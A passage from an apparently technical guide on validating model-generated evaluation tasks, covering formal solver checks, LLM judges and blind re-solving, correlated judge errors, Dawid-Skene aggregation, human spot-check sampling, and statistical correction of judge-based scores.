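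*Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2026) attaches tools of this kind to a large suite of generators. The theorem provers Vampire and E check logic items, the planner FastDownward handles planning problems, and the algebra program SymPy solves equations. The generators can draw from a very wide range of problems because nobody has to write a special solver for each. These tools can run for a long time on hard items, so the suite gives them more time at higher difficulty and stops any that stall. A timeout proves nothing about the item, so a developer should discard it instead of recording "no solution".

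In *Toward a General Framework for Evaluating Per-Domain Generalization*, a workshop paper at the planning conference ICAPS, Müller, Rudolph and colleagues (2026) use Z3 to check a generator that a model has rewritten. A person states the conditions for the items in formal logic, for example that every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower. GPT-5.4 nano then changes an existing generator to produce only items that meet them. Z3 checks each item, other tests check for crashes and impossible goals, and the model receives the failures and tries again. In three planning domains, the model produced a generator with no detected faults within three rounds, which took between 6 and 21 minutes. The pipeline also checks every item again when it is used, so items that violate the stated conditions are rejected even if the generator still has a fault.

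### What a proof leaves unchecked

An item can pass these checks and still not be what its designer wanted. In one of the three domains, satellites take pictures, and the condition was that at least one satellite starts with an instrument switched on. Every item met this condition, but the rewritten generator also supplied a suitably placed satellite for every picture, which made the items much easier. Nobody had asked for this, and no condition ruled it out. Müller and colleagues also don't yet check that items are legal in their domain, so a generator could in principle produce an item with blocks floating in the air.

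Formal conditions can also have unintended meanings. A planning goal lists only the facts that must hold at the end and leaves the rest open. A solver will accept the condition that the goal has a package inside a truck even if this is not in the goal, because the goal doesn't rule it out. Müller and colleagues had to add a separate way to state that the goal explicitly requires a fact.

A solver certifies one item at a time, but a proof checked by a tool such as Lean, which verifies every step of a mathematical argument, can cover all items at once. For the grid solver, the proof would show that the program returns the lowest total of any path that moves only right or down, for a grid of any size. The proof is short. The solver's formula is right for the starting cell, and it is right for any other cell if it is right for the neighbours above and to the left. No such proof exists for the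 solver that starts every total at 99, because the statement is false for large grids.

The proof shows that the code meets the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the prompt. In the faulty 5×5 family, the proof is valid, the solver correctly returns 17, and the verifier still fails a student that answers 13. The proof also doesn't cover the code around the solver, such as the part that rejects a 24 with a space before it.

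Someone must therefore compare the statement with the prompt. This is easier than checking a whole program, because the statement may be only a few lines long. Lacombe and colleagues reduce the work by generating many of the English sentences and their logical formulas together from paired rules, so a person can check each rule once instead of every item. They warn that some items may still not match their formal specification, even after solver checks, model-assisted reviews and several rounds of human auditing.

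## Using other models as judges

Somebody still has to compare the prompt with the code, and that can be another language model. Developers use other models to check a task family in three ways, which differ mainly in what the model sees:

| Procedure | What the model sees | Faults it can reveal | Faults it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | The prompt, the generator and the verifier | Wrong indexes, unjustified conditions, answer formats that the code can't read | A rule that the reviewer has read in the code and assumes is in the prompt too |
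| Blind re-solve | Only the prompt of one item | Missing rules, ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys | Faults that don't affect the sampled items; wrong answers that the verifier would accept |
| Vote on a disputed verdict | The prompt, a student's answer and often the verifier's verdict | False acceptance or false rejection of that answer | Anything that nobody has disputed |

The grid family whose prompt omits the two-move rule passes every test of its code, because the fault is in the prompt. The fault shows up only when someone else reads the prompt without already assuming the rule.

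A code reviewer could notice that the prompt doesn't forbid moving up, but it may assume the rule because it has just read a solver that looks only above and to the left. A blind re-solver that takes the prompt literally answers 13, which exposes the fault. A vote can't start until someone disputes the solver's answer of 17, and judges familiar with the textbook problem may then vote for 17.

### What reviewers find

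In the RESYN pipeline, the model that wrote the tasks also reviewed them. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) instead had a separate agent examine tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it reported critical issues in over 25.7% of the tasks. Removing the flagged tasks changed model rankings and raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Scores may have risen because the flagged tasks rejected valid answers, but removing sound, difficult tasks would also raise them.

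Model judges seem to report incomplete instructions more often than any other problem. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes five models reviewing 50 tasks from BIXBench, a biology benchmark in which experts had revised 17 tasks. Each model reported between 43 and 114 problems, and missing information in the instructions was the largest category for all five. In some tasks, the reference program relied on a choice of method that the instructions never mentioned. The experts' revisions addressed only 24 separate issues, so the models either found faults that the experts had missed or raised many false alarms.

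A model may be better at judging whether a question is valid if it also sees other models' answers. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) gave OpenAI's o1 each question with its answer key and several models' responses, and asked it to decide whether the question was valid. People found about 30 of the first 100 questions in GSM8K, a set of school math problems, to be invalid, nearly all because of grading issues. When o1 called a question invalid, it was right 98% of the time, but this figure doesn't measure how many invalid questions it missed.

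Model judges may also be too lenient on verifiers written by models. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports that model judges tended to overrate the correctness of model-written programs and underrate that of human-written ones. The judges also rejected some correct programs because they misunderstood a statement in the code.

### Solving the item blind

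A blind re-solver receives exactly what a student will receive. If the developer runs the re-solver's reply through the verifier, the check covers both the answer key and the code that extracts the answer.

The re-solver also can't be swayed by an answer it never sees. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which model judges read replies containing only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. These replies raised the average false acceptance rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 6.0% for o1.

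The main practical decision is which items to re-solve. If the missing rule changes the answer on one grid in 20, a random sample needs about 60 grids to have a 95% chance of including an affected one. Larger grids have more room for detours, so re-solving a few at the highest difficulty setting should reveal more than re-solving many small ones, as long as the re-solver can still solve them.

### Nine judges, two effective votes

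People usually deal with an unreliable judge by asking several judges and taking a vote, which works well if the judges' errors are independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how far the errors of nine models from seven families are from independent.

Kohli tested the judges on 1,000 items from each of three collections. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two short texts and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the better of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the most common label counted as correct. The judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the MNLI items.

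For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation φ between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both judges fail on exactly the same items. For example, two judges that are each wrong on 20% of items will both be wrong on 4% if φ is 0, and on about 10% if φ is 0.391, the average on MNLI. The number of **effective votes** follows from the same formula as the design effect, with judges in place of items:

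n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 judges and φ = 0.391:

n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

Five judges already provide 1.96 effective votes on average, and no number of judges with this correlation can provide more than 1/φ, or 2.56.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items, and 90.9% of those verdicts were correct, compared with 63.1% of majority verdicts on the other items. Unanimous verdicts were therefore more reliable, but about one in 11 was still wrong, whereas nine independent judges of this quality would almost never agree on a wrong answer. A developer who treated unanimous verdicts as gold labels would accept those errors as correct.

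The panel also barely beat its best member on MNLI and lost to it everywhere else. The table includes RewardBench, in which judges choose the better of two replies:

| Items | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

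For the last column, Kohli simulated judges that have the same error rates but vote independently. On the three collections with human labels, the simulation used different error rates for easy, medium and hard items, to account for some items being harder for all judges.

Other ways of combining the votes hardly helped. The stable methods that Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority's accuracy and the prediction, even with gold labels to weight the judges. A less stable method closed 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI. Relying on the best judge instead would require gold labels to identify it.

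Some of the shared errors may not be errors, because the items are ambiguous. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were among the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. The panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, which doesn't rely on majority opinion. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly reduced the number of effective votes, to 1.94 on MNLI.

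Stronger models still seem to make correlated errors when used as judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench items. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three judges provided only 1.41 effective votes. The correlation is uncertain (between 0.42 and 0.68) because the judges made few errors. Effective votes measure how much the judges add to one another and don't predict the accuracy of the majority vote, which was right 93.3% of the time.

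### How often different models make the same mistake

More encouragingly, Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same wrong answer every time. If that holds generally, a second model should expose most of the mistakes that asking the author model again would miss.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard, Helm, and 349 on another, run by Hugging Face. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on Helm, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where it would give 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.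 *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In that study, a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

Much of the conflict disappears once one looks at what each figure measures. Suppose models A and B answer 1,000 questions (the counts are invented). A is wrong on 200 and always repeats its errors. B is wrong on 150. Both are wrong on 80, and on 48 of those they give the same wrong answer. On 20 of the 48, B gives that answer every time it is asked. One pair of models then produces all of these figures:

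| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong (Kim and colleagues) | 48 / 80 | 60% |
| Correlation between errors (Kohli) | (0.08 − 0.2 × 0.15) / √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.15 × 0.85) | 0.35 |
| Share of A's errors that B matches when asked once | 48 / 200 | 24% |
| Share of A's repeated errors that B also repeats (Tan and colleagues) | 20 / 200 | 10% |

The third row is the relevant one for a blind re-solve because it gives m, the chance that a second model matches a wrong label. In the earlier example, 8.6% of the confirmed labels were wrong with m = 80%, and lowering m to 24% reduces that share to 2.7%. The figure from Tan and colleagues is probably too low to use as m, because it counts only the errors that the second model repeats every time.

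The task also affects how often models give the same wrong answer. Models that fail a multiple-choice question will often choose the same wrong option because there are only a few. Tan and colleagues used open questions with many possible wrong answers. Grid totals are like open questions when the mistake is an addition error, but more like multiple choice when it is a misunderstanding, because every model that assumes the two-move rule gets 17.

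The choice of models may also explain some of the difference. Tan and colleagues compared two 2024 models of quite different sizes. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.07 between frontier judges and small open ones, but 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies. Two current frontier models therefore probably share more than 9.6% of their repeated errors, though none of these studies measured that directly.

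### What remains unsettled for code

Kohli notes that correlations may differ when models review code, which he did not test. Hossain and colleagues ran a small experiment in which six frontier models judged whether programs were correct. The majority was right 80% of the time, and the errors had a correlation of 0.329, which gives 2.27 effective votes. This is close to the results on text, but the estimate is rough because the majority was wrong on only 12 programs.

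In another of their tests, small open models compared pairs of programs. The correlation between judges was only 0.04, so ten judges provided 7.3 effective votes. But the judges' majority vote was right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Judges whose answers are close to random are also nearly independent, so a high number of effective votes is of little use without a measurement of accuracy.

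None of these tests had judges check whether a verifier matches its prompt. Judges might differ more on that task than on multiple-choice items, because a program has many places to look for a fault. But they might also share the conventions that the author model left unstated. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found errors shared even between language models and a different kind of judging model. It lists unstated conventions as one possible cause, but its data can't separate that cause from others, such as shared training. If conventions are a major cause, panels will be weakest on faults like the missing grid rule.

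### Estimating error rates from agreement alone

A majority vote gives a poor judge the same weight as a good one. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each judge's error rates without knowing the true answers. Their example was patient records, where different doctors can record different answers to the same question.

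When applied to verdicts, the model assumes that a share π of the answers is valid, that each judge has its own true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR), and that the judges err independently of one another given the true verdict.

If these rates are known, Bayes' rule turns the votes into a probability. Suppose judges 1 and 2 vote PASS and judge 3 votes FAIL. One calculates two products:

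valid: π × TPR₁ × TPR₂ × (1 − TPR₃)

invalid: (1 − π) × (1 − TNR₁) × (1 − TNR₂) × TNR₃

The probability that the answer is valid is the product for "valid" divided by the sum of both products. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which the majority is probably wrong. Restated as verdicts, 20% of answers are valid, the three judges' TPRs are 75%, 65% and 90%, and their TNRs are 60%, 70% and 80%. The first two judges pass an answer and the third fails it. The products are 0.00975 for valid and 0.0768 for invalid, so the answer has only an 11% chance of being valid, because valid answers are rare here and the third judge is the most accurate.

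In practice the rates are unknown, so the method estimates the verdicts and the rates in turn:

1. Start with provisional verdicts, for instance the majority votes.
2. Compare each judge's votes with the provisional verdicts to estimate its TPR and TNR, and count the valid answers to estimate π.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is valid.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the numbers stop changing. An answer that is 70% likely to be valid counts as 0.7 of a valid answer and 0.3 of an invalid one.

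Take three judges that vote on 1,000 answers, half of them valid. To keep the example short, each judge is equally good at passing valid answers and failing invalid ones. All three agree on 510 answers. Judge A is alone against the other two on 110, B on 150 and C on 230. The estimated accuracies develop like this:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with the majority votes | 89% | 85% | 77% |
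| After one more round | 88% | 82% | 72% |
| When the estimates settle | 90% | 80% | 70% |

The counts match those expected from independent judges with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, so the method has recovered the correct accuracies without any gold labels. It works because independent judges rarely agree on a wrong verdict, so a judge that agrees with the others more often is probably more accurate.

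This method can help with human judges. On a data set described in slides from EACL, a computational linguistics conference, it labelled about 93% of the items correctly, three percentage points more than a majority vote. According to the slides, some items are also harder than others, which already violates the assumption of independence.

### Why it fails when judges share mistakes

Suppose that A is right 90% of the time, while B and C are two versions of one model that are each right 70% of the time and always vote the same way. All three judges agree on 660 of 1,000 answers, and A disagrees with B and C on the other 340.

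Measured against the majority votes, B and C are 100% accurate and A is 66% accurate. The next round changes nothing, because these scores make the method certain that B and C are right. It therefore uses B and C's verdict on all 340 disputed answers, although A is right on 270 of them. Overall, 70% of the method's verdicts are correct, compared with 90% of A's.

Real judges overlap less than this, but the effect can still cancel the benefit. In Kohli's study, the Dawid-Skene method scored 70.7% on MNLI, while a simple majority vote scored 72.0%. Its largest gain over majority vote was 0.8 points, on AlphaNLI.

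Adding judges doesn't necessarily help. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that a method that assumes judges err independently can get a constant share of verdicts wrong however many judges vote, even when every judge is better than chance. In these cases the judges sometimes reach the wrong verdict together, and the method treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence. The paper also constructs a case with three judges in which the method assigns near-certain probability to the wrong verdict, even though it uses the correct error rates for each judge.

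Some newer methods try to model what the judges share. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that separates the quality of an answer from other influences on the scores, such as a common preference for long answers. The method reduced errors by up to 26.8% compared with existing methods. But it's impossible to tell from the scores alone which shared influence is quality. One version of the method assumes that quality is the strongest. Where that assumption is doubtful, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of items rated by people. It would be doubtful for the grid family, where the strongest influence the judges share may be the textbook rule.

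The number of items also limits how much Dawid-Skene can help. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, had five models rate summaries on a five-point scale and compared the combined ratings with those of experts. With 1,600 summaries, the Dawid-Skene ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.555, compared with 0.521 for a simple average. With 50 summaries, the advantage nearly disappeared (0.529 compared with 0.526). Dawid-Skene has to estimate a table of 25 rates per judge for a five-point scale but only two rates for PASS and FAIL, so having few items should be less of a problem for verdicts.

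### Choosing the judges

The model that wrote a task family shouldn't judge it, since it tends to repeat its own mistakes. *TheoremForge* (2026), a pipeline that translates mathematics into formal statements, has a pool of seven judge models and excludes each from votes on its own output. Excluding models from the same family as the author also makes sense, since two Gemini models in that pipeline gave the same verdict 90% of the time, the highest rate within any model family.

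Judges should also come from different model families than the students. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key and scored the other models against it. The judge generally overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because they shared its wrong answers. It underrated more accurate models, which lost points wherever they were right and the judge was wrong. Filtering items before scoring can create a similar bias. If a developer keeps only the items on which a re-solver matches the key, the test will favour students that answer like the re-solver. Developers can't avoid this completely when the students come from every large company, but using re-solvers from several companies spreads the advantage.

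Judges from different companies can still make similar errors. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Mixing strong and weak judges makes their errors more independent than mixing companies does. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier models, the effective votes on RewardBench rose from 1.88 to 3.83 and the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three frontier models from different companies still did better on their own, at 93.3%. Hossain and colleagues recommend labelling about 100 representative items, measuring accuracy and correlation on them, and measuring again whenever the judges or the type of task change.

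### What to do with a disagreement

A disagreement is a reason to inspect an item, but it doesn't show which answer is right. In the 5×5 grid, four re-solvers may answer 17 while one correctly answers 13, so a majority vote would confirm the faulty key. It is better to ask each side for something that can be checked. The re-solver that answered 13 can give its path, and if the path adds up to 13 and breaks no rule in the prompt, the key is wrong regardless of how many re-solvers agreed with it.

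Agreement among judges also needs checking. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that a measure of disagreement is zero for every unanimous panel, whether the panel is right or wrong. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels product data, the developers accepted the 88.9% of labels that the majority of a panel confirmed. An expert then checked a random sample of 400 of these, which takes little effort and shows how far the panel's agreement can be trusted.

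It is tempting to skip the inspection and simply drop every disputed item, but this removes many items that are hard and sound. Take 1,000 items, of which 50 are faulty. Suppose a re-solver answers 60% of the sound items correctly and disagrees with the key on 90% of the faulty ones:

| | Matches the key | Disagrees with the key |
|---|---|---|
| Sound items | 570 | 380 |
| Faulty items | 5 | 45 |

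Dropping the disputed items reduces the share of faulty ones from 5% to 0.9%, but it discards 380 sound items to remove 45 faulty ones. The discarded sound items were too hard for the re-solver, so the remaining test can hardly distinguish students that are better than the re-solver. Judges that read a student's answer raise the same problem. According to the survey by Gupta and Joshi, answers on which model verifiers disagree are mostly wrong, but one verifier in the survey rejected about half of the correct answers to the hardest problems. Failing every disputed answer would therefore lower the best students' scores the most.

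The pattern of answers helps to decide what to inspect first. If several re-solvers agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key or the prompt is probably at fault. If their answers are all different, the item is more likely to be just hard, and the developer needs other evidence that the key is right. For example, when every re-solver fails a 7×7 grid, the developer can check the key with an exhaustive search written from the prompt alone. If the search confirms the key, the item should stay in the test.

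## Spot checks by people

A person creates a gold label by working out the right answer to an item or deciding whether a verifier marks it correctly. In a **spot check**, someone does this for a small sample and draws a conclusion about the rest. Each label takes minutes of skilled work, so a developer needs to know how much they can conclude from a few dozen.

### What a clean sample rules out

The rule for two programs that agree on many random grids also applies to task families. If a reviewer checks n randomly chosen families and finds no fault, one can be 95% confident that the fault rate among all families is below roughly 3/n:

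| Clean families | Fault rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A computer can compare two programs on thousands of grids, but a person can't review thousands of families.

The n in this rule is the number of families. Suppose each of the 40 families has 25 items and the reviewer confirms every answer. The 25 items share one verifier, so they mostly repeat the same evidence, and n is still 40. Setting n to 1,000 would wrongly put the fault rate below 0.3%, when it could be about 7% however many items each family contains. In an evaluation with 400 families, up to 27 could be broken.

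Finding one fault among the 40 raises the limit to about 11%. The limit is lower when the sample covers much of the evaluation. If the evaluation has only 80 families and the 40 sampled are clean, probably at most four of the others are faulty, which is 5% of the total.

Small samples are much better for finding common faults than for ruling out rare ones. If the author model makes the same mistake in 30% of its families, a sample of ten has a 97% chance of including at least one family with that mistake.

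### Which families and items to check

Faults tend to affect whole families of items, so the reviewer should first choose families and then look at a few items from each. Checking three items in each of 40 families reveals far more than checking 120 items in one family.

Families on which re-solvers disagreed with the key, or on which every strong model failed, deserve more attention because they are more likely to be faulty. A reviewer who looks only at these will find many faults but learn nothing about the rest of the evaluation, so the developer should also draw part of the sample at random from the families that no check has flagged.

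The results then need reweighting. Suppose 80 of 400 families have a flag, and the reviewer checks 40 from each group (the counts are invented):

| | Families | Checked | Faulty among those checked | Estimated total faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 40 | 16 | 32 |
| Not flagged | 320 | 40 | 2 | 16 |
| All | 400 | 80 | 18 | 48 |

The raw share of faulty families, 18 out of 80 or 22.5%, is far too high as an estimate for the whole evaluation because the sample overrepresents flagged families. Each flagged family in the sample represents two families, and each unflagged one represents eight. The estimate is therefore 16 × 2 + 2 × 8 = 48 faulty families, or 12%. The margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, mostly from the unflagged group. Even if all 40 unflagged families in the sample had been sound, around 20 of the 320 unflagged families in the evaluation could still be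 faulty.

Within a family, a sensible choice is one item that re-solvers disputed, one at the highest difficulty the reviewer can manage, and one picked at random.

### What the reviewer does

The order of the steps matters, because a reviewer who sees the key first may simply look for a reason to accept it. In the 5×5 grid whose prompt omits the two-move rule, anyone who knows that the key is 17 can find a path that costs 17 and move on. The reviewer should instead:

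1. Solve the item from the prompt alone, and write down every assumption that the prompt doesn't state.
2. Run this answer through the verifier and compare it with the key.
3. Read the code against the prompt in both directions. Every condition in the code needs a sentence in the prompt that justifies it, and every requirement in the prompt needs a check in the code.
4. Record a verdict on the family with a written reason, so that a second reviewer can dispute it.

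A reviewer who knows the textbook problem may also answer 17, but the written assumption "only right and down" then reveals the fault in the third step. Reviewers need to read the code even when every sampled answer is right. If the missing rule changes the answer on one grid in 20, three random grids have only a 14% chance of including an affected one.

*VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of programming problems with formal specifications, had at least two experts independently review each problem and give a written reason for accepting it or sending it back. This took about seven minutes per problem. At that speed, 40 families would take nearly five hours, though a generator and a verifier may well take longer to read. The experts' validation found 45 faults, running the specifications on test cases found 60, and two further manual reviews found 27, so reading does not replace the executable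 checks.

### What people found in model-made evaluations

In Automated Capability Discovery, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o write tasks and then attempt them. They asked crowd workers with experience of using language models to judge whether a task's instructions made sense and whether GPT-4o's answer was right. The workers saw the task's description, its instructions and the answer. They had up to two minutes per task and earned 25 cents for each.

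The human reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks valid. Their verdicts on the answers also matched the automatic scoring fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines the TPR with precision, the share of passed answers that the reviewers also considered right. It ignores answers that both the reviewers and the automatic scoring failed, so the TNR can't be calculated from it. The automatic scoring was slightly too lenient overall, but the judge model also failed a correct answer, GPT-4o's solutions of 1 and −2.5 to the equation 2x² + 3x − 5 = 0.

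Agreement was lower on the tasks that participants rated "Very Difficult". The judge may be worse at these tasks, but a crowd worker with two minutes may also be wrong about them, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations. The 92.2% figure also covers only the instructions, because nobody asked the participants to read the scoring code. A clear task with a faulty verifier would therefore count as valid.

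Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues (2025) checked more carefully in *YourBench*. Their system has language models write questions and answers about a supplied document. Twenty trained annotators rated 2,000 questions from 26 models, with three ratings per question. The sample covered all the models, kinds of document, difficulty levels and question types. A question was valid if most of its raters found it clear, sensible and answerable from the document. About 85% passed, and agreement between annotators was substantial (0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

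The annotators saw the model's answer, but they rated the question. A valid question can still have a wrong answer key, so the share of usable items may be lower than 85%.

The best author model by this measure was OpenAI's o3-mini, with 96% valid questions. Its questions were also the least varied, which suggests that it kept to kinds that are easy to get right. If the sample was spread evenly, each model contributed only about 77 questions, and a rate near 85% has a margin of error of eight percentage points. A sample of that size can separate good author models from poor ones, but it can't rank the top few.

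### Experts also make mistakes

Gold labels from experts can be wrong, and some of the best evidence comes from Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. The programmer writes a specification of the conditions the output must satisfy, and the prover checks that the program always satisfies them. The specification acts as a verifier, so if it omits a requirement, the prover will accept wrong programs.

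Several groups have audited the same set of 50 Dafny programs, which experts had translated by hand. *Clover* (2023) examined the 33 that suited its method and found six incorrect. In five, the description contradicted the conditions on the input, and in one the specification required almost nothing. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) later reported faults or ambiguities in nine more of the 50 and could repair only eight of the 14 examples that had failed by then. Some of the nine may be false alarms, because its automatic check can reject a complete specification.

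*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by requiring evidence that anyone can rerun. To show that a specification is too weak, it gives a second program that also satisfies the specification and an input on which that program and the original return different outputs. For example, one task asks for the smallest number of rungs to add to a ladder, but its specification requires only that the answer isn't negative. A program that always returns 0 satisfies this specification, but the original program returns 462 on one input.

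A model had labelled that specification as strong. But Silva and colleagues also tested labels that people had given to 218 model-written specifications, and 20 of them (9.2%) were contradicted by the evidence. Their counts imply the following table:

| | People called it strong | People called it weak |
|---|---|---|
| Allows only one output | 166 | 1 |
| Allows several outputs | 19 | 32 |

People recognised nearly every strong specification but missed 19 of the 51 weak ones. Readers seem to be good at confirming stated conditions but much worse at noticing a missing one. A few of the 19 misses may be defensible, since some tasks do allow several outputs.

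If spot checkers miss faults at the same rate, a clean sample gives a higher upper bound on the fault rate. A reviewer who notices 63% of faults and finds none in 40 families can conclude only that the fault rate is below about 11.5%, instead of the 7% that would apply if the reviewer noticed every fault.

The highest error rate comes from CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming problems with human-written specifications in Lean. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had AI agents write their own specification from each description and then try to prove it equivalent to the official one. Where the proof failed, the agents looked for the reason. They found that the official specification was arguably wrong in 80 problems, and that the description allowed a different valid reading in another 13. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. The agents wrote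 their own version before comparing it with the official one, as recommended above for people.

Human review can still find errors that automated checks miss. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report that expert review found errors in 21 of 300 model-written Lean problems that had already passed executable tests and model judges. Attempts to prove the programs correct exposed one more. Nine of the errors were misunderstandings that appeared in both versions of a problem's specification, so a proof that the versions agree could not have revealed them. A person had to compare the specifications with the original description to find them.

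### Correcting a score with audited rates

A spot check can also cover students' answers from a trial run. If a person labels some of these answers, the developer can estimate the verifier's TPR and TNR and undo their average effect on the score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, do this by solving the observed-score formula for the true accuracy a:

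a = (observed score + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Suppose a student gives 1,200 answers and a person labels 200 of them, chosen at random. The verifier passes 96 of the 120 valid ones and fails 72 of the 80 invalid ones, so its true positive rate is 80% and its true negative rate is 90%. The verifier passes 52% of the other 1,000 answers. Correcting for its errors gives a score of (0.52 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 60%.

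The correction removes the bias but makes the result less certain. With n unlabelled answers, m₁ labelled valid ones and m₀ labelled invalid ones, Lee and colleagues give the variance as

[ s(1 − s)/n + (1 − a)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + a² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / (TPR + TNR − 1)²

where s is the observed score. The first term is the usual sampling error, and the other two come from the audit. In the example, the margin of error grows from 3.1 points for the raw score to 8.4 points for the corrected one. It would be 4.4 points if the two rates were known exactly, so most of the uncertainty comes from the audit, and scoring more answers would hardly reduce it. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten answers of each kind first, and then more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty.

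The method is fragile because it divides by TPR + TNR − 1. Dividing by 0.7 enlarges errors by a factor of 1.4, but dividing by 0.1 enlarges them tenfold.

Error rates measured by auditing one student may not hold for another. Suppose a second student is also right 60% of the time, but writes in a format that the verifier parses more reliably, which gives a TPR of 90%. Its observed score is 58%. Correcting this with the first student's rates gives 69%, which widens the gap between the two students from six points to nine, even though they are equally accurate.

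In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) reports a case in real data where correcting a judge's marks with the same TPR and TNR for two student models produced a confident result in favour of the wrong student. The students answered biology questions, and two judge models marked the answers. Depending on the judge, TPR + TNR − 1 was 0.09 or 0.18 for one student's answers and 0.38 or 0.53 for the other's. Fiedler recommends estimating this factor separately for each student and reporting it, along with the difference between students, before anyone trusts a corrected comparison.

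Correction suits a judge model whose errors are scattered and hard to remove. If an audit shows that a program rejects every answer with a leading space, the developer should instead fix the program and rescore the answers. The variance formula assumes independent labels, so it overstates confidence when the labels come from only a few families.

### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

In the example, the audit alone is enough to estimate the student's accuracy. The 200 labelled answers are a random sample of the student's work, and 120 of them are valid, which gives an accuracy of 60% with a margin of error of 6.8 points. This estimate is more precise than the corrected score. Audited rates are mainly useful when the developer can apply them to several students, but Fiedler warns about assuming that the rates carry over from one student to another.

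**Prediction-powered inference** makes better use of the same labels. It starts from the average verdict on the unlabelled answers and adds the average error that the labelled ones reveal:

estimate = average verdict on unlabelled answers + average of (label − verdict) on labelled answers

People passed 120 of the 200 labelled answers and the verifier passed 104, so the verifier's pass rate was eight percentage points too low. Adding eight points to 52% gives 60% again. This method doesn't use the TPR or TNR, so it doesn't assume that they are the same for every student, but it needs labelled answers from each student.

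When verdicts are poor, the verifier's errors can add more noise than its verdicts remove. A tuned version therefore takes a weighted average of this estimate and the plain average of the labels, with the weight that gives the lowest variance. For the example, the margins of error are:

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Correct the score with the audited TPR and TNR | ±8.4 points |
| Use only the 200 labels | ±6.8 points |
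| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | ±5.3 points |

The tuned estimate, which combines the 200 labels with the verdicts, is as precise as an estimate from about 330 labels alone. Even with an unlimited number of verdicts, it would only be as precise as an estimate from about 380 labels.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that no unbiased method that treats the verdicts as a black box can reduce the number of randomly sampled labels needed for a given precision by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the true labels. They also show that if the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the answers of the model it judges, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at most halve the number of labels needed.

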